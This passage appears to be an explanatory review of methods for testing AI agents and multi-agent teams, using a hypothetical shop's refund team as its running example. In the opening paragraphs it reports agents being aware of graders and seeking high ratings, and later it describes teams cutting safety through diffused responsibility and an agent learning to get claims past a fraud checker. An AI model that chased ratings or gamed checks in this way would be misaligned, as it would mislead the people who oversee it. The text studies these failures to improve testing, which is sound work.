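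The two sides will find it harder to agree on evidence from inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. That shows awareness at most, and an agent can know about its ratings without pursuing them. The evidence from Claude Fable 5 is stronger, because interfering with its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The shop can't run either check on a rented model, so it has to rely on the supplier's evidence or on contrasting tests of its own.

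Motives matter most when the shop tries to correct the agent. Suppose the shop gives a low rating to every false report of a payment. An agent that wants high ratings will stop making such reports and pass the next test, but only because it has learned what now earns a high rating. Puria (2026) notes in *Puria's Shortform* that rewarding a behaviour can also strengthen the motive behind it, so the correction might make the agent more eager for ratings. Supporters of behavioural testing can address this problem without settling what the agent wants. The shop can set aside some situations where ratings conflict with customers' interests, never use them for training or feedback, and test the corrected agent on them.

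## Whether testing single agents shows how their organisation will behave

When a customer asks the refund team for $300 back, the outcome depends on what the customer-service agent writes, how the fraud-check agent reads it, and which roles the supervising agent has assigned. Recent experiments suggest that tests of single agents often aren't enough to predict the team's behaviour, so the shop may not be able to test each agent once and then combine them freely. Researchers have developed ways to test the organisation itself.

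### What an organisation adds

A role is a position with duties and permissions, such as fraud checker, that different agents can hold at different times. A norm is a rule that binds whoever holds a role, for example that a fraud checker never issues refunds. Delegation is passing a task, and sometimes the authority to decide, from one agent to another. In an open system, agents join and leave while the system runs, as they would if the shop added agents to the refund team for the holiday season.

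A system of ten agents, each with ten possible states, has $10^{10}$ joint states. At a thousand tests a second, testing each joint state once would take almost four months, and adding an eleventh agent would increase that to more than three years. The Alan Turing Institute, in *Multi-Agent System Testing*, considers comprehensive testing infeasible for more than a small number of agents.

Many faults involve only two or three agents, so a tester could cover every pair and triple instead. Adding an eleventh agent to a team of ten creates 10 new pairs and 45 new triples. Covering their states takes 10 × 100 + 45 × 1,000 = 46,000 tests, which is manageable, but some failures appear only in the full team.

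### Teams that are less safe than their members

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, which could not message one another. The first task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000.

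No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost at least

$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1{,}445$$

dollars per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how far to sacrifice each goal.

The teams sacrificed safety more than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task therefore does not show that the gap will be small on another.

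The teams missed more sepsis cases, but this also saved money, so the results do not mean that the teams were worse programmers. The same model balanced detecting sepsis against saving money differently in a team than it did alone, and testing the single agent would not have revealed this.

Diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, seems to explain most of the gap between single agents and teams in the sepsis task. Across the models, single agents caught an estimated 24 points more sepsis cases than teams. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams based on Mythos Preview did these things less often than single agents, even though any of their nine agents could have done them. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for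 the three behaviours, only 4 points of the difference remained. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Reviews by other agents did not consistently close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole team, and one programmer became the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. The specification appeared to make agents more cautious without making them test more, while the safety lead restored the testing.

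The refund team could similarly make the supervising agent responsible for each customer receiving the right amount, and let it stop any refund. The shop could test this arrangement by planting a fault between two agents, such as having the customer-service agent report amounts in cents while the fraud-check agent reads them as dollars. Each agent would still pass its own tests, and the shop would learn whether any agent detects the wrong totals.

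### When each agent serves a different person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users share a limited resource. In 77 scenarios, it compared a single coordinator agent that serves all users with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can exchange messages.

In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while the teams achieved 30%. Agents also became less active as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of 4 acted at least once, compared with 10% in teams of 16, so the larger teams averaged fewer active agents (1.6 compared with 2.6). Testing one agent, or even a team of 4, would not have revealed this decline.

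The remedies that worked differed between environments:

| Shared resource | A common problem | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Few agents acted, and none set priorities for the group | An extra agent as team lead |
| Clinic calendar | Agents did not give urgent patients a same-day appointment | Stricter booking instructions, with which Opus 5 teams succeeded in 95.3% of cases instead of 70.5% |
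| Group orders and bookings | Agents placed the order before reading a relevant message | Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages |

With the new instructions, the clinic teams did better than the coordinator, which succeeded in 84.3% of cases, so separate agents need not do worse. But having a team lead made little difference to group orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and let only a lead check out, 47.4% succeeded, about the same as the 45.5% that succeeded when rerun unchanged. Blocking orders until agents had read their messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

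The refund team could have the same problem with messages. If the fraud-check agent sends a warning while the customer-service agent is issuing the refund, both have done their jobs and the shop still loses the money. The payment software could prevent this by refusing a refund while there is an unread message about the order.

Handovers are a common source of failure in other teams too. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in 1,642 records from seven agent frameworks into 14 types. System design accounted for 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and the checking of results for 23.5%. These percentages do not show how often teams fail. Better role definitions alone raised success by 9.4% in one experiment. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may fail in different proportions.

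### Covering the structure of an organisation

A tester can check whether the tests have exercised every part of an organisation's structure. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) draw the organisation as a graph that connects agents to the tools they may use, the tools they must not use, and the agents they can hand work to. Each agent and connection becomes an obligation that at least one test must exercise.

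In the refund team, say all three agents may look up orders, and each has one further tool of its own, for issuing refunds, recording fraud decisions or assigning roles. The shop forbids every other combination of agent and tool. The customer-service agent exchanges cases with each of the other two. This gives 19 obligations:

| What the tests must exercise | Whole team | Involving the fraud-check agent |
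|---|---|---|
| Each agent takes part | 3 | 1 |
| Each agent uses each permitted tool | 6 | 2 |
| Each ban on a tool holds when a request tempts the agent to break it | 6 | 2 |
| Each handover takes place | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 7 |

Tests of whether agents can use forbidden tools need positive evidence, such as a record that the software blocked an attempt. If the fraud-check agent never tried to issue a refund, it might just be that no test gave it a reason to.

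The number of obligations grows much more slowly than the number of joint states. The largest of the ten workflows that Kahani and Bagherzadeh examined had 12 agents and 12 tools but only 167 obligations. If each agent had ten states, its agents would have a trillion joint states.

To exercise an obligation, a language model writes a customer's message and revises it up to four times based on what the agents do. In one case, the goal was to make an assistant hand a conversation to a Spanish-speaking colleague. The first three messages failed because the assistant answered them itself. In the fourth, the customer invited the assistant to connect them with someone who could help in Spanish, and the assistant handed over the conversation.

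Across the ten workflows, the generated tests exercised 45 of 65 permitted uses of tools and 31 of 41 handovers. They led agents to try to use a forbidden tool in 23 of 248 cases. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation once, with simulated tools and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. The results are good evidence that the method can find gaps and violations, but weak evidence of how often current agents break restrictions. Full coverage also doesn't show that the agents' answers are correct, because an agent sometimes invented a plausible reply when a tool returned garbled data, and still passed.

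*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) measures whether tests detect faults planted in an organisation using 14 kinds of change, such as removing a handover, lifting a restriction or swapping an agent. The researchers created 1,084 faulty versions of ten workflows and ran the agents 29,601 times, repeating tests three times and taking the majority result. Tests that mainly checked whether the agents completed the task caught only about half of the permission violations. In the refund team, for example, if the fraud-check agent gained permission to issue refunds, customers would still get their money and the task would count as a success.

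Replacing an agent doesn't change the list of obligations. If a shop replaces its fraud-check agent, its coverage report could therefore look complete but describe tests of the old agent.

### Proofs for any number of agents

Testing each possible team size is impossible if there is no upper limit, but a proof can sometimes cover them all. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with a cutoff, a team size large enough to show every relevant behaviour of larger teams. If $S(n)$ is the system with $n$ agents, then $c$ is a cutoff if, for every property $\varphi$ in a suitable logic,

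$$S(c) \text{ satisfies } \varphi \iff S(n) \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ for all } n \ge c.$$

A model checker then has to examine only teams of up to $c$ agents.

Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the approach to agents that join and leave during a run. They give each agent two extra states, "waiting to join" and "gone", which turns an open system into a fixed pool of agents that are not all active. They also prove that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every open system. A solution therefore needs assumptions:

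- Every agent follows the same finite model, or one of a fixed number of models.
- Only a finite number of agents join during any one run, although there is no limit on that number.
- The agents interact in a restricted way.

The third assumption has two versions. In the first, an agent's next state may depend on which actions the others take but not on who takes them or how many do. If $\ell$ is the agent's state, $a$ its action, $X$ the set of the other agents' actions and $e$ the action of the environment, its next state $t$ must satisfy

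$$t(\ell, a, X \cup \{a\}, e) = t(\ell, a, X, e).$$

In these systems, it makes no difference to an agent whether another agent did the same thing. An algorithm can always settle the question for such systems. A rule that only one agent may handle an order at a time does not meet this condition, because it matters whether a second agent has also claimed the order.

The second version allows such rules by having only one action happen at a time, performed by a single agent, by one agent together with the environment, or by everyone at once. The algorithm for these systems sometimes returns no result, but the results it does return are reliable. A cutoff for a team with fixed membership also works for an open team if new agents join only at the right phase of the work.

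Kouvaros and colleagues tested this second algorithm on trains that share a tunnel. They confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel together. But they also found that the signal may stay red forever, because a train can leave the system while inside the tunnel and so never report that it has left the tunnel.

The refund team could fail in the same way. Suppose a customer-service agent locks an order so that no other agent can refund it too. If the supervising agent removes the first agent before it pays the refund, the order stays locked and the customer never gets the money. The lock could expire, but only after the team has checked with the payment provider whether the refund was paid, as with any unconfirmed refund.

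Although agents that learn soon differ from one another, the shop can still use one model for all of them if it models only what the payment software allows each agent to do. Like a shield, a proof based on this model could rule out double refunds but could not guarantee fairness.

### When a member, a role or a rule changes

When a new member joins, the shop needs to test its handovers and the whole team at the new size, since Paliskara and colleagues found that larger teams can be less active. To test how the team handles a departure, the shop should remove a member in the middle of a case as well as between cases.

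Reassigning roles can cause failures even if the agents themselves stay the same. Suppose the supervising agent moves the fraud-check agent to customer service. The tests should show that the moved agent can no longer approve claims, that its successor can, and that every unfinished check has a new owner. They should also cover the moved agent's memory, because after months of looking for fraud it may treat honest customers with suspicion.

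Rules can also change during a task. In October 2026, the Daily AI in Testing Briefing wrote that agents repeat outdated decisions in over a third of test cases when business rules change partway through. The figure comes from *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different situation. Its agents had no written policy and had to discover a hidden rule that determined which of four actions was best in each case. They could try out invented cases to do so. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. One factor stopped mattering, another began to matter in its place, and a third now had the opposite effect.

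On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, the six models that had learned something useful lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after the change, and none fully recovered. In 36.3% of eligible runs, the agent described the same rule before and after the change, though this figure doesn't measure whether its decisions stayed the same. Making the agents try more cases did not help, and the researchers suspect that the agents chose uninformative ones.

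For the refund team, this is closer to fraudsters changing their methods than to the shop changing its policy. *When Context Changes* (2026) is more relevant to announced changes. In its tests, models often gave an old value after repeated updates, even though the current one was still in their context. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made such mistakes but always answered correctly when given only the current information.

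The shop can make the same comparison. During a long case, it lowers the limit for refunds without a fraud check from $200 to $100, then raises it to $150. The customer then asks for $170. A second copy of the agent handles the same request but has been given only the $150 limit. If the second copy requests a fraud check and the first doesn't, the earlier limits are causing the mistake. The payment software should also check the current limit at every refund. The shop has to specify which limit applies to claims made before the change, or the tester cannot tell which decision is right.

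### Replacing the fraud-check agent

Suppose the shop replaces its fraud-check agent with one based on a newer model and changes nothing else. These are the tests it needs to repeat:

| Tests | Repeat? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks on honest and fraudulent claims | All | The results describe the old agent |
| Structural obligations | The 7 that involve the fraud-check agent | The other 12 connections are unchanged |
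| Customer-service agent on claims that need a fraud check | All | It may have adapted to the old agent |
| Customer-service agent on claims that need no fraud check | A small sample | A change here would be a surprise |
| Supervising agent's assignment of cases | Those that depend on the fraud-check agent's speed or decisions | The new agent may be slower or refer more cases |
| Block on double refunds | No, if the payment software is unchanged | It does not depend on the fraud-check agent |
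| Block on unapproved refunds above $200 | Yes | It must accept the new agent's approval and reject the old one's |
| Whole team, including cases open during the switch | All | Mistakes can arise between agents that each work correctly |

When a new fraud-check agent replaces the old one, the customer-service agent needs new tests even though nobody changed it. If it has learned to get claims past the old fraud-check agent by mentioning damage in transit, the new one may react differently. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that different models fail in characteristic ways within a team, so the new agent may also make kinds of mistakes the other agents have never seen.

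Recorded cases are useful for the first round of tests, but they contain no answer if the new agent asks a question that the old one never asked. The shop should also repeat the whole-team tests after a few weeks, once the customer-service agent has had time to adapt to the new agent.

### Testing the parts or only the whole

Testing each agent separately costs less than testing the whole team and makes faults easier to locate. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens. A developer who tested only the whole team would have to pay for a full round of tests after every change, and a failure would not show which agent to repair.

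Tests of single agents can sometimes predict a group effect. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that identical agents with the same information tended to crowd onto the same option. The paper predicted the average amount of completed work from how often agents made each choice, assuming that they chose independently, and this accounted for the average loss from crowding. Suppose a shop has ten agents that each send one refund a minute through either of two payment providers, and each provider can handle five a minute. If each agent picks the first provider 90% of the time, the team will complete only about six of every ten refunds. The shop can calculate this without running the agents together, provided it measured their choices under the conditions the team will face.

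Predictions from tests of single agents fail when one agent's behaviour depends on another's. Suppose the old fraud-check agent misses 10% of fraudulent claims and the customer-service agent catches half of those, so the shop pays 5% of fraudulent claims. A new fraud-check agent misses only 5%, which should reduce the share paid to 2.5%. But if the customer-service agent starts to rely on the new agent and stops checking for fraud, the shop still pays 5%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes from such interactions that checking the components cannot replace checking the system.

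Supporters of testing the parts can answer that the prediction relied on the assumption that the customer-service agent would keep catching half of the missed claims. The shop can monitor this assumption, but only if somebody has thought of it. In the sepsis task, the programmers' work was safe only if someone tested the finished program on real data. The need for that test is obvious in hindsight, but nobody was assigned to run it.

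The evidence supports testing the parts separately for most routine changes, but not using those tests to predict how safe a new team will be. The shop needs whole-team tests for results that no single agent controls, such as whether the customer ends up with the right amount. When one of these tests fails, engineers can look for the wrong assumption and add a smaller test that catches the same mistake without running the whole team.

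## How to choose testing techniques, before and during validation

An agent that updates its memory every night leaves little time for testing, and few teams could apply every technique after every update. A team can choose techniques in advance, based on what it knows about the system, or during testing, based on the results.

Suppose the shop can test its refund team in three ways:

- Rewording: the tester phrases a claim differently and checks that the decision stays the same.
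- Payment faults: a simulated payment provider delays or loses its confirmations.
- Simulated fraudsters: a language model plays customers who want money the shop doesn't owe them.

### Metamorphic testing

Rewording is a form of metamorphic testing, which compares a program's outputs for related inputs instead of comparing each output with a known answer. Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, define a metamorphic relation as a property that must hold over several inputs and their outputs. If $P$ is the program, $x$ an input and $T$ a change to the input, the simplest relation is

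$$P(T(x)) = P(x).$$

Other relations predict how the output should change. If the price of a broken vase doubles, for example, the refund should double too.

This makes the test oracle much easier to write. The shop may not know whether a doubtful claim deserves a refund, but it knows that the customer's name should make no difference. However, these tests miss consistent mistakes, so an agent that rejected every claim would pass every rewording test.

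An agent's decisions on the original and reworded versions of a claim can differ by chance. Suppose an agent pays a certain claim 90% of the time. Two runs of the same claim then disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, so one disagreement after rewording is weak evidence that the wording mattered. If the tester runs each version five times and compares the majority decisions, chance disagreements fall below 2%, but the test takes five times as much computation.

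### Matching techniques to the system

One group at the workshop that Farrell and colleagues report on proposed a way to choose techniques in advance. The group rated each of its case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics:

| Characteristic | What the rating describes |
|---|---|
| Openness | How far the environment is beyond anyone's control |
| Risk | The severity of a failure multiplied by its probability |
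| Change | How often and how much the environment, requirements and implementation change |
| Software, hardware and perception complexity | Three separate ratings |
| Regulation | How strict the rules of the sector are |
| Uncertainty | How little the developers know about the environment |
| Human control | How far people can supervise and control the system |
| Human take-over time | How quickly a person would have to take over |

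The ten ratings form a profile of the system. A second profile shows how much the system needs properties such as safety, security and fairness. The group suggests drawing similar profiles for techniques, showing how well each handles each characteristic, and looking for a technique whose profile fits the system's. For instance, run-time monitoring may suit a high-risk system because it can suppress dangerous actions.

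The group rated the case studies but did not draw profiles for the techniques, so the matching step remains a proposal. With invented ratings for four of the characteristics, it might look like this for the refund team:

| Characteristic | Refund team's need | Model checking | Run-time monitoring | Simulated fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Change | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Uncertainty | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
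| Openness | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

No single technique meets every need. Monitoring and simulated fraudsters together meet all of them except handling change, where each scores one point too low. Model checking handles risk best but would have to be combined with other techniques to meet the other needs.

Farrell and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective and not as points on a numerical scale, so adding up the gaps and picking the technique with the smallest total can mislead. A gap of two points on risk may be far worse than a gap of one point on each of two other characteristics. Another assessor might also give different ratings, and the report contains no test of how closely assessors agree.

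The rating for change also barely distinguished the case studies, which all scored 2 or 3 on it. It combines changes that call for different techniques. For example, the shop must rewrite its tests when the refund policy changes, but rerun the existing ones when the agent gains a new memory.

### Different techniques for different parts

A team can also divide the system and choose a technique for each part. Farrell and colleagues describe an autonomous rover with four components, each with a statement of its assumptions and guarantees. Engineers verify each component with the technique that suits it best and use the statements to connect the results.

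For the refund team, the connections could be:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent | Order records are correct | Summaries of claims are accurate | Rewording |
| Fraud-check agent | Summaries are accurate | It rejects most fraudulent claims | Simulated fraudsters |
| Payment software | Payment records are correct | It never refunds an order twice | Model checking |

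This arrangement is useful for a team that learns, because a change in one part need not invalidate all the test results. If the customer-service agent updates its memory, the shop can retest that agent's summaries. As long as they are still accurate, the results for the fraud-check agent stand. But the shop has to state the guarantee precisely, because accurate summaries can still steer the fraud-check agent by always mentioning damage in transit first.

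### Predicting the kinds of fault

Another way to choose in advance is to predict what will go wrong. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013), in *Testing techniques selection based on ODC fault types and software metrics*, propose two steps. An organisation first uses data from its earlier projects to model which types of fault a new program is likely to contain. It then works out which types each technique tends to find and combines the techniques accordingly. (ODC, or orthogonal defect classification, is a standard way of sorting software faults into types.)

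In *Reliability-Oriented Verification of Mission-Critical Software Systems*, Pietrantuono (2009) compared functional, statistical, stress and robustness testing by the types of fault they found. He argues that no technique is best in every context and that the same technique generally gives different results on different systems.

Say the shop's records suggest the following figures for its three techniques:

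| Type of fault | Share of expected faults | Found by rewording | Found by payment faults | Found by simulated fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misapplied policy | 60% | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Mishandled payment delay | 30% | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Weakness to fraud | 10% | 20% | 0% | 70% |

Rewording would find 0.6 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 32% of all faults. Testing with payment faults would find 27%, and testing with simulated fraudsters would find 22%. If the techniques detect faults independently, the best pair is rewording and payment faults, which together would find 57.5%.

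Now suppose the agent learns to apply the policy better but becomes more trusting, so that 60% of its faults are weaknesses to fraud, 30% are policy mistakes and 10% concern payment delays. Simulated fraudsters would now find 49% of the faults, rewording would find 27%, and tests with payment faults would find less than 10%. Although the techniques are the same, the earlier prediction of the agent's faults is no longer accurate. Choosing techniques by fault type therefore works best when past projects resemble the current one, but a learning agent's faults may soon change even within one project.

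### Learning the choice from results

The same three researchers also developed a method that learns in two stages, described in *A Learning-Based Method for Combining Testing Techniques* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2013). Before testing starts, a machine-learning model learns from past testing sessions how a session's features relate to each technique's performance. During testing, a second algorithm adjusts the selection of test cases as results arrive.

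In the experiments, the model used features of past sessions to characterise the techniques' performance accurately. Adding this knowledge to the online algorithm improved fault detection compared with any single technique and with a random combination of techniques. The random combination is the more demanding comparison, because almost any mixture can beat a single technique if the techniques find different faults. A method that beats a random mixture must have learned something about when to use each technique.

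For the refund team, the first stage might show that testing with payment faults usually reveals the most problems after a change of tools, and that testing with simulated fraudsters usually reveals the most after a month of honest customers. After the next change of tools, the shop would start with payment faults and try another technique if they revealed no problems.

### Bandit algorithms

Choosing testing techniques online, during validation, resembles choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts. A gambler wants to play the machine that pays best but has to spend some money on the others to find out which one that is. A bandit algorithm balances trying uncertain options (exploration) against repeating those that have done well (exploitation). In testing, each technique is a machine and each failure it reveals is a payout.

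Almulla and Gay (2021), in *Learning How to Search*, use an algorithm called upper confidence bound, or UCB. After $t$ choices, it picks the option $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q_t(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}},$$

where $Q_t(a)$ is the average reward from that option so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen it, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. The second term is a bonus for options that the algorithm has rarely tried.

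Suppose the shop has run 200 tests, counts each failure as a reward of 1, and sets $c$ to 0.5:

| Technique | Tests | Failures | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 120 | 12 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.205 |
| Simulated fraudsters | 50 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.163 | 0.203 |
| Payment faults | 30 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.210 | 0.243 |

The algorithm chooses payment faults next, although they have the lowest average, because 30 tests are too few to dismiss them. If 11 more of these tests reveal nothing, the score for payment faults drops below that of rewording and the algorithm switches to rewording. With $c$ at 0.2, it would have chosen rewording straight away.

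### What bandits have achieved in testing

Spieker and Gotlieb used a contextual bandit, which also considers the test case it is about to change. They tested an image classifier on 10,000 pictures, with seven kinds of change such as blurring, rotating and turning upside down. The choice of picture matters because each change affects some pictures much more than others. Turning the picture upside down caused mistakes for 74.6% of cars but only 14.9% of aeroplanes, while removing the colour caused mistakes for 28.1% of birds and 4.8% of ships.

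For each picture, the bandit chose one change, checked whether it altered the classifier's answer, and updated its estimates. The classifier correctly identified 96.6% of the original pictures, 72.9% of those with randomly chosen changes and 54.0% of those with changes the bandit had chosen. Trying every setting of every change would have taken 59 tests per picture instead of one. The bandit took 0.1 seconds per picture, compared with 0.06 seconds for random choice, a difference that would hardly matter for an agent that takes a minute to handle a claim.

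Almulla and Gay applied bandits one level higher, to choose the fitness functions that guide a search for tests. They added UCB and another learning algorithm to EvoSuite, a program that generates tests for software written in Java, and gave it three goals:

- For triggering exceptions (errors that interrupt a program), both algorithms did better than EvoSuite's usual setting, all the functions together and a random selection. They also found faults that the other methods missed.
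- For making the tests more varied, both algorithms again achieved the goal better. But random selection found more faults.
- For detecting planted faults from their effect on the program's output, no method was significantly better at the goal.

The algorithms rewarded for varied tests produced them, but varied tests were an imperfect substitute for tests that find faults. A shop that rewarded techniques for producing unusual conversations could make the same mistake in choosing its reward.

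Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, used a bandit algorithm to mix four test generators. They wanted to learn a finite-state model of a program by sending it inputs and observing its outputs. To check a proposed model, a generator looks for a sequence of inputs for which the program and the model give different outputs. One generator uses every input, while the other three save time by concentrating on inputs that seem relevant. In a toy model of a coffee machine, leaving out two apparently useless buttons reduced the number of tests from 112 to 12. But a generator that leaves out a button that matters can miss a difference, so a mixture is safer.

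Their algorithm, EXP3, gives each of $K$ generators a weight $w_i$ and chooses generator $i$ with probability

$$p_i = (1-\gamma)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

When generator $i$ finds a disagreement, the algorithm multiplies its weight by $e^{\gamma/(p_i K)}$. Kruger and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.2. Each of the four generators starts with a 25% chance of being chosen, and one success raises that to about 28%. The term $\gamma/K$ keeps every generator's chance at or above 5%. A success multiplies the weight of a generator with a 5% chance by 2.7, compared with 1.2 for one with a 25% chance, to compensate for its fewer opportunities.

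Kruger and colleagues tested the method on 23 models of components from ASML, a maker of chip-making machines. Each model got 50 runs with a fixed budget. The mixture learned 12 of the models in at least 80% of the runs, compared with 3 for a leading existing method. It gained little on small and medium-sized models. They left out the smallest industrial models because the bandit algorithm needs time to learn which generator works best. That is a concern for the refund team, whose agent may change again before the algorithm has learned how to test it.

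### Adaptive testing of language models and agents

Researchers have begun to apply adaptive selection to language models and conversational agents. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) uses a search instead of a bandit to select metamorphic relations for testing language models. *AdaT$^2$* (2026) proposes adaptive changes to tests for conversational agents. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) treats the evaluation of language-model agents as a bandit problem in which the evaluator uses the outcome of each scenario to pick the next. It argues for adaptive testing, instead of an equal number of tests for every scenario, when failures are rare, serious and of many kinds.

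No study appears to have tested adaptive selection of techniques on a multi-agent system that was itself learning. The image classifier, the Java programs and the ASML components stayed the same while the algorithms learned how to test them. Hudson and colleagues tested a group of agents whose adviser learned, but their tester used the same technique throughout.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could save a series of snapshots of a learning team, plant known faults in each, and give the same number of tests to a fixed mixture of techniques, a random mixture and a bandit. They could then count how many different faults each one found. Until somebody does this, the evidence for using bandits on such teams comes from systems that do not change.

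### When an update changes which technique works

*Datamorphic Testing* (2019) compares software that keeps learning to a higher-order function, which here means one that turns data into a new function. Such software is hard to test because existing techniques test ordinary functions, which turn an input into an output. A bandit algorithm adds to the difficulty because its record of what worked may describe an earlier function.

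Suppose the shop has run 400 rewording tests and 100 tests with simulated fraudsters. The agent then learns to cope with unusual wording, but a series of honest claims also teaches it to trust photographs of damage. The shop runs 50 more tests of each kind:

| Technique | Failures before the update | Failures after it | All results counted equally | Old results counted at one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
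| Rewording | 40 of 400 (10%) | 1 of 50 (2%) | 9.1% | 5.6% |
| Simulated fraudsters | 4 of 100 (4%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 6.7% | 10.7% |

Simulated fraudsters now reveal six times as many failures per test as rewording does, but rewording still has the higher plain average across old and new results. If the new failure rates continued, it would take 113 new tests of each technique to reverse the order. If each old result had one tenth the weight of a new one, 12 would be enough.

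The UCB formula above uses a plain average, and the EXP3 weights only ever grow. Both algorithms keep exploring, so they would eventually notice the change, but old successes would slow them down. A simple remedy is to shrink the old counts after every update. If $F$ is a technique's running count of failures, $N$ its running count of tests, and $f$ and $n$ the new results, the shop calculates

$$F \leftarrow \lambda F + f, \qquad N \leftarrow \lambda N + n,$$

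and uses $F/N$ as the average reward. With 50 tests of a technique per update, $N$ settles at $50/(1-\lambda)$, which is 500 tests for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 100 for $\lambda = 0.5$. A lower $\lambda$ lets the shop react faster but makes the estimates less precise. It would make sense to use a low value after a change of model and a high one after a single new memory, though a single memory can occasionally change a great deal.

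The same problem arises when a language model does not learn in use but something around it changes. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) found that past success rates became less reliable when the tested set-up changed, and that feedback during testing was then particularly valuable.

### When engineers repair what the tests find

Even if an agent never learns, a technique becomes less productive as engineers repair the faults it reveals. Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Coverage and Operational Profile-based Testing for Reliability Improvement*, designed a method called covrel around this effect. It divides the possible inputs into groups and decides how many tests each group should get. If $\theta_i$ is group $i$'s share of the failures that users would be expected to meet, based on the last round of tests, the group's priority in round $k$ is

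$$\pi_i^{(k)} = \gamma\,\pi_i^{(k-1)} + (1-\gamma)\bigl(1-\theta_i^{(k-1)}\bigr),$$

after which the method rescales the priorities to add up to 1. Bertolino and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which gives the old priority and the latest results equal weight.

Covrel's rule moves tests away from groups that have just produced many failures, whereas a bandit moves tests towards them. Moving away makes sense if engineers repair each fault before the next round, because the remaining faults are then likely to be elsewhere. Within each group, covrel also favours tests that run rarely exercised code. In experiments on 18 versions of four text-processing and compression programs, it did better than testing by expected use alone in more than 80% of cases.

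The refund team needs a mixture of the two. Once engineers fix a mistake in the payment software, the shop can move its tests elsewhere. But habits learned from ratings can return after a repair, so some tests should stay where the failures were.

A later version of the method, in *Adaptive Test Case Allocation, Selection and Generation* (Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues, 2019), explicitly assumes that the tester can always tell success from failure, that test runs are independent, and that a test's result does not depend on earlier tests. The method still runs if these assumptions fail, but false results can make it assign tests to the wrong groups, and it may behave differently each time. A refund agent that remembers its tests breaks the last two assumptions unless the shop tests a read-only copy.

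### Rare failures give little guidance

A bandit learns from rewards, so it has little to learn from when failures are rare, as the most serious ones usually are. Suppose payment faults cause a double refund in one of every 500 tests, and simulated fraudsters cause one in every 1,000. If the shop runs 300 tests of each, there is a 41% chance that neither technique causes a double refund, in which case the shop learns nothing about which is better. According to the formula for comparing two versions, the shop would need about 26,000 tests of each to distinguish these rates reliably.

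Partial rewards can help because near misses are more common than double payments. The tester could reward a technique whenever the agent tries to send a second refund, even if the shield stops it, or sends a refund without checking the payment record. These rewards are useful only if techniques that cause near misses also tend to cause double payments, and the experience with varied tests shows that a plausible substitute may not work.

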